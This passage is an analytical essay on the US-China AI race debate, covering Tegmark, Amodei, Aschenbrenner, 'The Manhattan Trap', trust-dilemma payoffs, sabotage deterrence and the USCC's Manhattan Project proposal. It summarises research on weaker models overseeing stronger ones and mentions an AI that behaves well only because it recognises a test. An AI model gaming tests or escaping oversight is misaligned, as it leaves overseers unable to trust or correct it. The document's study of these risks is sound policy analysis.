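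Gordon, a reader who liked the criticism of the entente, was disappointed by this part. To most people, "tool AI" suggests something like a hammer, which does nothing unless someone picks it up. Tegmark's definition would include an agent that works alone for weeks, provided that people could control it in some sense. Gordon thought this was just a new name for what the field already called safe, aligned or controllable AI, and that advising people to build AI safely did not tell them how. He's right that the term doesn't describe a particular kind of machine. But Tegmark adds a rule that a company must show its system is controllable before building or selling it. If the company can't, the government doesn't have to prove that the system is dangerous.

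That rule is easy to apply to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because its domain is so narrow that people can readily show they control it. A general assistant that manages someone's daily affairs is much harder to judge, and it is also what customers want. One commenter asked where OpenAI's o1-preview, then a new reasoning model, would fit. Nobody knew how to give a confident numerical guarantee for it, but banning it, and perhaps abandoning that whole line of research, would put a country at a disadvantage against any rival that continued.

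Another reader, Tamsin, objected that even a well-behaved tool could help somebody build an AI that was not a well-behaved tool, since a harmless superhuman assistant might write "world-ending code" when asked. Tegmark answered that reasonable standards would presumably ban unrestricted assistants and allow more limited ones. This makes his proposal more consistent, but it also permits less than "full steam ahead" suggests.

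The numerical standard is the hardest part of the proposal. Another reader compared it to giving your uncle an honesty score, since an AI system doesn't have tolerances that engineers can measure, as machine parts do. Testers who see no failures need about three million hours of operation to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in a million per hour. Many copies of an AI system running at once could reach that total quickly, but the result would mean little if the system behaved well only because it recognised the test. A single failure could also be catastrophic, leaving no chance to correct it. Tegmark could reply, consistently with his view, that this is a reason not to build AGI, but then the proposal amounts to a ban of unknown length.

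It would also face the problem of better algorithms, which MIRI later tried to solve by restricting research. A commenter expected better algorithms to make AGI possible on ordinary computers in about ten years. He thought governments would have to inspect each other's secret military sites and eventually confiscate personal computers, but he did not think they would do so, however frightened they were.

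### What others disliked about the entente

Tegmark focused on the risk of losing control of AI. Haydn Belfield asked what rival governments would do if they learned that the democracies planned to leave them behind for good. Amodei hoped they would eventually accept his offer, but Belfield thought they might respond with sanctions, cyber-attacks or blockades. He joked that the plan amounted to telling the Chinese Communist Party about the plan to contain it and asking it not to interfere. Connor Leahy agreed, calling Anthropic's and Aschenbrenner's rhetoric warmongering, naive and counterproductive.

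In *AI #86*, the newsletter issue that collected these reactions, Mowshowitz also thought the first problem with the plan was how its targets would respond. He liked most of "Machines of Loving Grace", but found this part bizarre. Amodei assumes alignment is solved, but Mowshowitz thought the way people solved it would probably determine whether democracies or dictators benefit. A method that makes AI obey its owner leads to a very different world from one that gives AI good values of its own, and Amodei never chooses between the two.

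Oliver Habryka compared the essay to planning light shows with nuclear explosions. People could do marvellous things if they could shape a nuclear blast however they liked, but they have no idea how to shape one. Mowshowitz thought the analogy went too far, though he agreed that the essay's assumptions were easy to forget.

T. Greer also doubted that the truth would spread democracy as reliably as Amodei expected. Greer argued that supporters of Western liberal democracy cannot win free elections in many countries, which together hold most of the world's people, and that better information would not necessarily change that.

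Andrew Critch defended the essay as a necessary answer to the question of what future people were fighting for. He thought its most important readers were the people building AI, whom a positive vision could help to cooperate. Critch was 97 percent confident that researchers could solve the control problem, but he gave a 25 percent chance that they wouldn't. Mowshowitz considered the 97 percent figure absurd and noted that Anthropic itself was far less certain. Someone who accepts Critch's figures could still oppose a race, since a one in four chance of failure is terrible when everyone may die, but the figures don't imply that both sides are bound to lose.

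Several critics rejected the entente but struggled to propose an alternative. The journalist Robert Wright discussed both essays on a podcast shortly before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, he and the host disliked the Chinese government and wanted a better plan than an arms race, but admitted that they had no great answers.

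### Amodei on the race

In early 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, Jordan Schneider interviewed Amodei for ChinaTalk and asked how someone who had long warned about racing had come to his view of export controls. Amodei said he still feared a race, especially a close one. If the United States and China were nearly even, both would find it rational to keep going, and nothing would stop them. He concluded that the United States needed a wider lead, because with a two-year lead it might be able to spend six months making its own systems safe.

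"Machines of Loving Grace" did not specify the size of the lead, and Amodei's rough answer now resembled Aschenbrenner's. He added that a country can lengthen its lead by going faster or by slowing its rival, and he liked export controls because going faster leaves less time to be careful. He admitted that the whole approach might be futile. The six months would also help only in the narrow range of cases Mowshowitz had described, where alignment is hard but not too hard.

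Amodei was sceptical about cooperating with China but thought Americans should try. He could imagine treaties or shared goals that made things 10 percent safer, and said "we should absolutely seize that 10%". He also hoped that DeepSeek would copy Anthropic's safety methods, which fits Tegmark's point that a company should want its competitors to control their AI. He thought both governments would need a convincing demonstration that AI endangered civilisation before they agreed to anything larger. The existing arguments worried him, but he thought they were nowhere near strong enough to make two competing superpowers stop. He told people who wanted a pause that their "number one task" was to develop that evidence.

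Amodei and Tegmark disagreed most about who should have to prove their case. Tegmark wanted companies to prove that AGI was safe, while Amodei wanted the people calling for a pause to prove that it was dangerous. Within one country, Tegmark's rule is normal for hazardous products. A drug company, for example, can't sell a new pill just because nobody has shown that it kills people. Amodei replied that Western AI companies can all be made to follow the same law, but that the United States and China are in something like anarchy. He may be right about how governments will behave, but requiring proof of danger is risky as a safety policy, because the first demonstration convincing enough to stop two superpowers might itself be a catastrophe.

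Tegmark later wrote that people who identify with the AI safety community had increasingly split into two camps. He said one camp wanted to "race to superintelligence safely" because its members thought superintelligence was inevitable and their own side should build it.

### The evidence about control since 2024

Some later research supports Tegmark's doubts about control. In 2025 his group studied whether a weaker AI model could oversee a stronger one. The researchers set an overseer against an adversary in four games, varying how capable each was, according to a summary on Tegmark's forum page. They then estimated how well a chain of overseers would work, with each trusted model checking a somewhat stronger one. When the strongest system was 400 points ahead on the Elo scale, which is also used to rank chess players, they estimated a success rate of about 52 percent for a debate game and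 below 15 percent for each of the other three.

Aschenbrenner's plan for muddling through relies on a similar chain, so these numbers are discouraging for it. They come from simple games, however, and researchers may find better ways to check a stronger system. The study gives a reason to doubt one proposed method, but it can't show that every method will fail.

Amodei's own assessment also changed. By June 2026 he was writing that the risks were "clearly here" and calling for binding regulation like that of cars, airplanes or drugs, which is close to Tegmark's comparison. This makes Tegmark's worries harder to dismiss as speculation, although Amodei was writing about AI risks in general and was not conceding that nobody can control AGI.

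The evidence has therefore strengthened the case for the modest version of Tegmark's premise, that companies are building more powerful systems without a proven way to control future ones. That is enough to make a race reckless. To call it a suicide race, Tegmark would also have to show that whoever finishes first will almost certainly lose control, and neither the experiments nor Amodei's change of tone establishes that.

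## "The Manhattan Trap": the race argument tested on its own assumptions

Tegmark's case against racing depends on the claim that whoever builds AGI will lose control of it. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, depends on much less. It takes two assumptions from the people who wanted to race and argues that anyone who holds both should be afraid to race. The paper came out in December 2024, a month after the congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. Katzke worked at Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, and Futerman had published *Against Aschenbrenner* five months earlier.

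The first assumption is that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to the first state that builds it. Katzke and Futerman think this requires very fast progress around the level of superintelligence, because a slow climb would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. The new system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since America could not impose its will on a country that can still destroy American cities.

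The other assumption is that governments are fairly rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care most about their own survival. International relations scholars call this defensive realism. Aschenbrenner has to assume something similar, because a Chinese government that had never thought about superintelligence would not be racing to build it.

Katzke and Futerman do not argue that either assumption is true. If superintelligence isn't militarily decisive, their argument fails, but so does the case for a crash programme to get it first.

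### A rival's preventive attack

Nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because the victim could strike back. In a 1990 joint statement, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce the incentive for a first strike by prioritising weapons that would survive one. Superintelligence, as Aschenbrenner describes it, could find and destroy such weapons. A government that believed him would see a rival's project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres or chip factories while it still could. Amodei's talk of an "eternal 1991" gives Beijing and Moscow more reason to worry.

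An attack on American data centres would risk nuclear retaliation, but the attacker might hope to keep the war small by using cyberattacks or conventional missiles. Katzke and Futerman think these options could make an attack more likely, because a leader who would never order a nuclear strike might order a cyberattack.

They conclude that the United States could race without a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions:

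1. Its nuclear-armed rivals have not understood what superintelligence means. But then the United States has no reason to race.
2. The United States can hide how close it is. This seems unlikely, because a project of the necessary size would show up in energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
3. China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning to leave the American project alone. This requires a very close race, in which neither side has any time to spare for safety.

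If China can steal the research, the United States gains no lead, but if the research is secure, China has more reason to attack. Soviet spies stole research from the original Manhattan Project despite its secrecy.

The third condition is awkward for Aschenbrenner, who wants America to have a long lead so that it can slow down without being overtaken. If "The Manhattan Trap" is right, a longer lead gives China a stronger motive to eliminate it by bombing.

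But the list leaves out the case in which China knows it is losing and still doesn't attack, because an attack looks too dangerous or unlikely to work. Aschenbrenner expects governments to protect their data centres by threatening nuclear retaliation, which could deter China in this way. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also oppose racing, but they give several reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. They argue that leaders will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical, and that cyberattacks might not stop a large programme. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless.

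They still think a government might take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if it could see that a rival's systems were going through an intelligence explosion. War could also start by mistake. AI is harder to count than missiles, so two governments might both believe they were ahead. A government might also enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already crippled its defences.

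The political scientist James Fearon questions the military assumption itself. In his contribution to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that nuclear powers could protect their arsenals with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues reply that an unjustified fear of a first strike can still make a government quick to attack. The danger of war depends on what leaders believe superintelligence can do, so if Fearon is right but leaders don't believe him, a race could carry the same risk of war without providing the military advantage.

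### Loss of control and the speed of progress

Katzke and Futerman argue that people are more likely to lose control of superintelligence if it gives a decisive military advantage than if it doesn't. They take no position on how likely loss of control is.

Loss of control would do more harm, because a system that can defeat the armed forces of every major power can also defeat those of the country that built it. It would also be more likely. A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, probably caused by AI systems taking over AI research, and such a leap leaves researchers the least time to adapt their control methods to much stronger systems. Racing makes this worse by moving money and people from safety work into making the systems more capable.

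This is a good argument against anyone who wants to combine a decisive lead with gradual, manageable progress. It is less damaging to Aschenbrenner, who already expects a sudden leap and says it frightens him. He could accept the whole argument and answer that it shows why America needs a two-year lead. Katzke and Futerman would then return to the danger of war, since a rival would want to destroy a two-year lead.

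### Concentrated power at home

Even if the United States avoided a war and kept control of the system, whoever commanded the system would have the same advantage over the rest of the country that the country had over its rivals. That might be one company, one project leader or one part of the security establishment. A coup would become much easier, and Katzke and Futerman think democracy would survive only through the goodwill and competence of a few people.

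Aschenbrenner wrote that he hoped to rely on the wisdom of the American founders, who divided power so that nobody would have to trust a single ruler. A secret crash programme gives the courts, Congress and the public little chance to decide how to divide this power. As a safeguard, the system could be designed to refuse unlawful orders, as a soldier should. But someone has to work out which principles override the operator's instructions, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could do this well in a hurry. They are also not sure that superintelligence and democracy are compatible at all.

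This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to race in order to save democracy. But it fits badly with the assumption that states seek survival, because the people who decide whether to race may also be the ones who would end up in control, and concentrated power could attract them. The Chinese Communist Party would presumably not see the end of liberal democracy as a loss. So this danger gives governments a much weaker reason to stop the race than it gives American citizens to oppose it.

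### If no decisive advantage arrives

A race could also go badly because the assumption behind it was wrong. In a post written at Convergence Analysis, Mateusz describes two countries that race for supremacy, fail to get it, and end up with much more destructive armed forces and a worse relationship. Neither dares to strike the other, so they fight proxy wars, and AI systems may be part of the command of their nuclear weapons.

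He doubts that even an enormous technological lead lets one country impose its values on another at an acceptable moral cost. His most extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal where a few dozen or a few hundred people with Stone Age technology have violently rejected every attempt at contact. The example is weaker than it looks, because outsiders have little to gain from conquering the island. But the qualification about moral cost is important, because Aschenbrenner and Amodei both hope that the losers will accept an offer, and neither says in much detail what the winner should do if they refuse.

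### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Each government could choose to race even if racing would be terrible for everyone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected than if both did. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* attributes this view of the race to people who say they would like to stop but can't, because China would carry on.

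Here is a version with payoffs from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The American payoff comes first in each cell.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing is worth an extra point to each country whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 2.

Katzke and Futerman think that the two highest payoffs are the wrong way round. A country that races alone risks an attack, then loss of control, then the collapse of its own political system. It would do better if nobody raced. Exchanging those two payoffs gives a trust dilemma:

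| Trust dilemma | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States and China now each prefer to hold back if the other holds back, and to race if the other races. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one where both hold back and one where both race. These are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither country can do better by changing only its own choice.

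Let *p* be the probability that China restrains itself. The United States has an expected payoff of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from racing. Restraint is better when *p* is above 50 percent.

The payoffs in the paper are more lopsided: 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraining alone. With these, restraint is better as soon as *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. (The paper's table has to be read with the column player's payoff first. In the usual order, its numbers would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did, which contradicts the text.)

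Katzke and Futerman say that the necessary level of trust falls as mutual restraint becomes more attractive compared with mutual racing. That's not quite right, because the level also depends on the payoff from racing alone. It equals *L*/(*L* + *G*), where *L* is what a country loses by holding back when its rival races, and *G* is what it gains by holding back when its rival does too. In the 4-3-2-1 example *L* and *G* are both 1, and in the paper's example *L* is 1 and *G* is 8. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2 in the paper's example, mutual restraint would still beat mutual racing by 9 points, but the necessary level of trust would rise from 11 percent to 50 percent.

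The argument therefore depends heavily on how bad it would be to win, and how bad it would be to hold back and lose. Someone who expects America to win without a war, keep control of the system and remain a democracy will prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma again. If holding back and losing is worth −10 instead of 0, with the paper's other payoffs unchanged, the threshold rises to 58 percent. Aschenbrenner would probably choose a payoff like −10.

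"The Manhattan Trap" itself gives an example of how a rational government could race despite the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States regards Chinese domination as no better than extinction, it will build superintelligence. It should hold back only if it can reduce the chance of China building it to below 10 percent, which is why so much of the argument depends on verification.

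### When self-interest favours a pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, tried to work out when states would face each kind of game. Their preprint, which has not been peer-reviewed, models two states that each choose to race or pause. If a racing state wins, everybody faces a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses is slower but perfectly safe. A safe win is worth 1, and the loss from a catastrophe, *C*, can be any multiple of that.

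Take two evenly matched states, a winner who gets everything, and little uncertainty about how much capability superintelligence requires. With the paper's settings for this case, its formulas give these results:

- If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, they face a trust dilemma.
- If *C* is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

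Suppose one state is far enough ahead to have an 88 percent chance of winning if both make the same choice. The leader will pause if its rival does, but the rival will keep racing until *C* reaches about 3.6. It will probably lose anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting corners. This counts against Aschenbrenner's expectation that China will accept a deal once America is clearly ahead. His offer to share the benefits would help, however. If the loser of a safe race receives 30 percent of what the winner gets, the rival's threshold falls to about 2.2.

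These numbers depend on the model's assumptions. The oddest is that a state that pauses can still reach superintelligence first, with no risk at all, so a "pause" is closer to very careful development than to the halt that MIRI wants. The model also assumes that both governments agree about *C*, which nobody knows how to measure. RAND researchers have built related models. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) includes returns that countries earn along the way, and *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) found that adding risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

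This argument assumes that leaders believe the danger is real. They will want to race if they believe that winning would bring a large advantage, but they will see a trust dilemma only if they also believe that winning could ruin them. A president could easily accept the first claim and dismiss the second. The complacency that Rendall and colleagues think might prevent a war would also lead governments to underestimate the risk of losing control.

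Some leaders might believe in the danger and race anyway. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton considered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run that risk, and set the highest acceptable probability at three in a million. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect much less caution in a race for superintelligence. They write that officials might accept a risk above 10 percent if the alternative was to fall behind.

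Roussel and colleagues argue that people are becoming more worried. In one American poll, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. As evidence that governments are more worried too, they cite Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park, and the founding of national AI safety institutes. Those actions all date from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence of how governments see the risk in 2026.

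### What inspectors would have to see

If the paper's payoffs are roughly right, an agreement can survive with fairly poor inspections, because each country only has to think it somewhat likely that the other is keeping its word. Katzke and Futerman expect trust to grow once each government has watched the other hold back for a while. Satellites can already detect the construction of huge data centres, and whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips could provide more evidence.

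"The Manhattan Trap" then explains why successful arms treaties are so rare, drawing on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. An inspection has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but it may also reveal things that help an enemy. For example, an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns which other weapons are there. If a government can't check its rival's compliance without revealing too much about its own forces, it may prefer an arms race.

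Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that this problem is mildest when inspectors can easily tell military from civilian uses of a technology, and when neither the economy nor the armed forces depend on it much. AI in general meets neither condition, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty covering all of it is infeasible. They think a superintelligence project is different because it would need the very largest data centres, and because the economy doesn't depend on a technology that doesn't exist yet. Governments could also protect their secrets by keeping military AI on separate computers.

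This is probably the weakest step in the paper. Three months later, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that some of the world's most powerful companies were already financing projects aimed at superintelligence. A company may train its next commercial model and its attempt at superintelligence on the same chips, and they may even be the same model. Satellite images can't show which one a company is training. An inspector would have to know what the chips were doing, which is the sort of information that companies and armies want to hide.

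Knowing about a rival's progress could also do harm. In an early model of AI races by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, which Roussel and colleagues build on, competitors who know too much about each other's progress spend less on safety. Ideally, inspectors would report only whether a country was keeping the agreement.

Because the paper focuses on superintelligence, it also makes no case against trying to stay ahead in AI generally, which Katzke and Futerman describe as the dominant aim in American politics at the time. But two countries that compete to build ever better general systems might reach superintelligence without either deciding to start a project to build it. To prevent that, an agreement would need to set a limit below superintelligence, which would restrict some of the ordinary competition that the paper doesn't argue against.

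Katzke and Futerman worry little about enforcement. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI had written in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman answer that rational states would have no reason to build one if they trusted each other even a little. They add that the fear of war might be enough to deter them, though a country will fear an attack only if someone seems ready to carry it out.

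### Sabotage as deterrence

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang build their whole strategy on that readiness. Mateusz recalls that in 2023 Wang said America must "move fastest on the technology". In March 2025 all three rejected a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, because they thought China would see it from space and would not wait until America could dictate terms.

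They also rejected a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the same abilities that would trigger a halt, and because a treaty without verification would be unenforceable. Their alternative is "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that tries to gain dominance through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished.

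The attacks would form a ladder:

1. Spies find out what a rival is building.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage the training process, so that the finished system disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles destroy the data centre or its power station.
5. The conflict spreads to other targets.

Defending against all this would be extremely hard. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers, disloyal employees and sabotage during construction.

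Deterrence of this kind has one clear advantage over the argument in *The Manhattan Trap*, which is that it may restrain even a president who thinks alignment is easy. If he expects China to wreck the project, he has less to gain from racing alone.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe this situation already exists but needs care to maintain. They want governments to make each step of escalation clear in advance, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. The Americans and Soviets similarly limited missile defences in 1972 to keep each side vulnerable. Inspections would help attackers spare data centres that only run consumer services. The standoff would not last indefinitely, but while it lasted, countries that wanted better AI would have an incentive to accept verification.

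This is nearly the opposite of Aschenbrenner's advice to lock down the laboratories. Hendrycks and colleagues think the attempt would be self-defeating, partly because more than a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and partly because China might attack a laboratory it could no longer see into.

Critics have doubted that the threat would work. Rendall and colleagues are unsure that cyberattacks could stop a programme. If cyberattacks failed, the attacker would have to choose between giving up and firing missiles at a nuclear power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes mutual sabotage as a possible default, but one that is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can stop it. Its precedents are attacks on the nuclear programmes of Iran, Nazi Germany and North Korea, none of which was an attack on a major nuclear power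 in peacetime.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who co-wrote the triple-risk paper, had already assessed deterrence in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They call it promising because it slows both sides down, but they fear escalation. They also point out that better surveillance and computer security could make secret sabotage impossible, leaving only the threat of a missile strike, which they consider dangerously unstable.

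Mowshowitz had already doubted that there would be a clear moment to attack, and two governments may disagree about which training run is intolerable. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining the thresholds for an attack among the hard problems that remain. A government that sets its threshold too high may act too late, and one that sets it too low may start a war over a minor advance in AI.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a more modest strategy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They advise the United States to make itself more resilient and learn to counter its rivals' military AI, rather than try to win the race or slow it. This makes sense if countermeasures can keep up with the new weapons, but it offers little protection if anyone builds a superintelligence that nobody can control.

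### Whether verification is feasible

Research in 2025 and 2026 has been more encouraging about locating computers than about determining what they are doing. Hendrycks and colleagues describe chips that use signal delays to estimate their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, usually enough to identify the country. Tamper-evident cameras could show that declared chips are still in place, and satellites could find undeclared data centres. But the researchers propose these tools mainly against smugglers and terrorists, and admit that the chip features would not give perfect security. A superpower could put far more skill and money into cheating than those groups could.

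For the harder problem, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could act as inspectors, an idea they call "speculative but increasingly plausible". The AI would examine the code and commands inside a data centre and report only whether the operators were following the rules. That would largely remove the conflict between transparency and security, because no foreign official would see anything secret. Both governments would still have to trust the inspector, and each would have good reason to suspect that the other had tampered with it.

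Roussel and colleagues leave verification out of their model, though they mention the lack of it as a practical obstacle. Two states might therefore both benefit from a pause and still fail to agree on one. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still considered it an open question whether anyone could verify a moratorium and whether states would accept the necessary monitoring. They also expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run, the problem that led MIRI to propose restrictions on research. Katzke and Futerman had conceded in a footnote that algorithmic progress, or training spread across many sites, would make control harder.

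Rendall and colleagues are more hopeful about joint safety research, which does not require inspectors. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want anyone to launch a Soviet missile without orders. The same reasoning favours sharing alignment research, as Mowshowitz had argued against Aschenbrenner.

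The payoffs determine how good verification has to be. If a government needs to be only 11 percent confident that its rival is holding back, satellite photographs and a few well-placed spies might be enough. If it needs to be 58 percent confident, it will probably want to know what is running on the rival's chips, and nobody has yet shown how two hostile powers could let each other check this.

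## Washington after the essays: the proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) advises Congress on what trade with China means for national security. In its *2024 Report to Congress*, delivered on 19 November 2024, it recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commissioners listed this first among the ten most important of the report's 32 recommendations, and all twelve voted to approve the report. A month later, "The Manhattan Trap" warned against this kind of programme.

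The commission can only advise Congress. In the LessWrong comments on *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, one reader asked how often Congress carries out such recommendations and whether anyone was betting on this one. There was a prediction market on it, but few people had traded.

### What the commission asked for

Under the recommendation, Congress would give the executive branch the authority and money to sign broad, multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The secretary of defense would also give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority in the Pentagon's system for urgent orders. A supplier has to fill DX orders before serving other customers.

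The commission's proposal is much more limited than Aschenbrenner's Project. It has no budget, deadline or director, and it leaves the companies in private hands. It also doesn't address alignment, loss of control or Chinese theft of the finished system. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly so that America would have time to stop and check its work, but the commission called for the race without mentioning any reason to pause.

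The proposal is unclear about what the programme was supposed to build. The commission defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains, and then adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. That addition goes beyond AGI to something close to superintelligence, and the dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe depend on building systems of that kind.

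### The evidence behind the recommendation

The AGI recommendation is in a chapter called *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*. Most of the chapter's evidence on AI shows that America was ahead. The United States led in advanced chips, computing power, cloud services and AI models. One estimate put Chinese chipmakers about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Alibaba's chairman said in April 2024 that Chinese companies were at least two years behind in AI. The commission thought censorship might hold them back further, since a company had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that its model would refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

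China showed signs of catching up. By June 2024 some analysts thought that models from Baidu and Zhipu roughly matched GPT-4 by some measures. Between 2019 and 2022 the share of the most elite AI researchers who worked in the United States fell from 65 to 57 percent, while China's share rose from under 3 percent to 12. China's government had also put at least $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014.

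None of this is about AGI, though it could reasonably lead someone to want America to spend more on staying ahead. The AI section, about 26 pages long, never uses the term "AGI", and neither does the chapter's closing discussion of what the competition means for the United States. A freelance journalist who went through the whole report of nearly 800 pages found AGI only in the recommendations. Yet one of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

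The journalist also found basic mistakes in the chapter, which refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI "a closed model" when it is a company. A reader who welcomed his criticism thought these errors were irrelevant, because people can get the details wrong and still be right that AGI would be enormously important. The journalist answered that a commission whose top recommendation was an arms race could have found someone who knew the product names to check the draft.

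They disagreed more seriously about what the missing evidence meant. The journalist thought that if the commission could not find evidence of a Chinese race to AGI, there probably wasn't one. That goes too far, because the chapter never examines whether China was pursuing AGI. The missing evidence weakens the case for the recommendation but is little help in judging what China was doing. The reader, who also doubted that China was racing yet, thought that public statements from 2017 were nearly useless as a guide to what Chinese leaders privately wanted seven years later.

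### Whether the commissioners got the idea from Aschenbrenner

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum said that the commission's background work predated Aschenbrenner's involvement. The dates support this, since the chapter draws on a hearing held on 1 February 2024, four months before "Situational Awareness" came out. Helberg gave an opening statement at that hearing, which was titled *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*.

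But the background work doesn't explain the recommendation, because the chapter doesn't argue for an AGI programme. The commissioners could have added the recommendation at almost any time before they finished. The USCC says its report is current as of 11 October 2024, so they would have had four months to read Aschenbrenner. Amodei's essay appeared that month, very probably too late to influence the recommendation.

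The wording of the proposal also doesn't show whether the commissioners drew on Aschenbrenner. The AI section mentions neither him nor Amodei, and people had been comparing AGI to the Manhattan Project for years. It also omits most of what was distinctive in Aschenbrenner's plan, including the locked-down laboratories, the time for safety work and the later offer to China. Perhaps the commissioners read him and kept only the simple call to race that Mowshowitz had feared people would take from the essay. They could also have reached the same position without reading him, since the technology industry had been warning Washington about China for seven years.

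### The industry's older argument about China

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this history from 2017, when the Chinese government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. The 2026 article draws heavily on a then-forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell.

In 2017, according to a New Yorker story that Transformer cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about an "AGI Manhattan Project" in China and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. Aschenbrenner didn't join OpenAI until years later.

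Other companies invoked competition with China for other purposes. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors. Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, and Scale AI, then run by Alexandr Wang, pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion in this period, and Scale won one worth $249 million. Helberg was a senior adviser to Palantir's chief executive while he served on the commission. Transformer doesn't show that the warnings about China won the companies those contracts, and some of the people who issued the warnings surely believed them.

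The case for export controls also came before the essays. In 2021, a national commission on AI chaired by Eric Schmidt called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and five times as much Pentagon spending on AI. The Biden administration imposed broad restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, twenty months before "Situational Awareness". Jason Matheny, one of the people behind the restrictions, had worked on existential risk at Oxford.

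Transformer reports that senior officials in the Biden administration grew more worried about AGI after ChatGPT came out. Three ideas became popular in policy circles: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate everyone else for good. These are nearly the same as the first three steps of Aschenbrenner's argument. He may have helped to spread them in the administration's last months, but they were already circulating in Washington.

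With Amodei, some of the influence ran the other way. He credited the entente strategy to a draft from RAND, which, like the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. The people who shaped the 2022 export controls had overlapped at that centre and in the White House science office. So when Amodei recommended keeping chips from rivals, he was partly defending a policy that the government already had. (Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.)

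### What race language justified under Trump

The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. David Sacks, who became the White House's AI czar, said the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke the order, which had held back American companies regardless of whether China would do the same.

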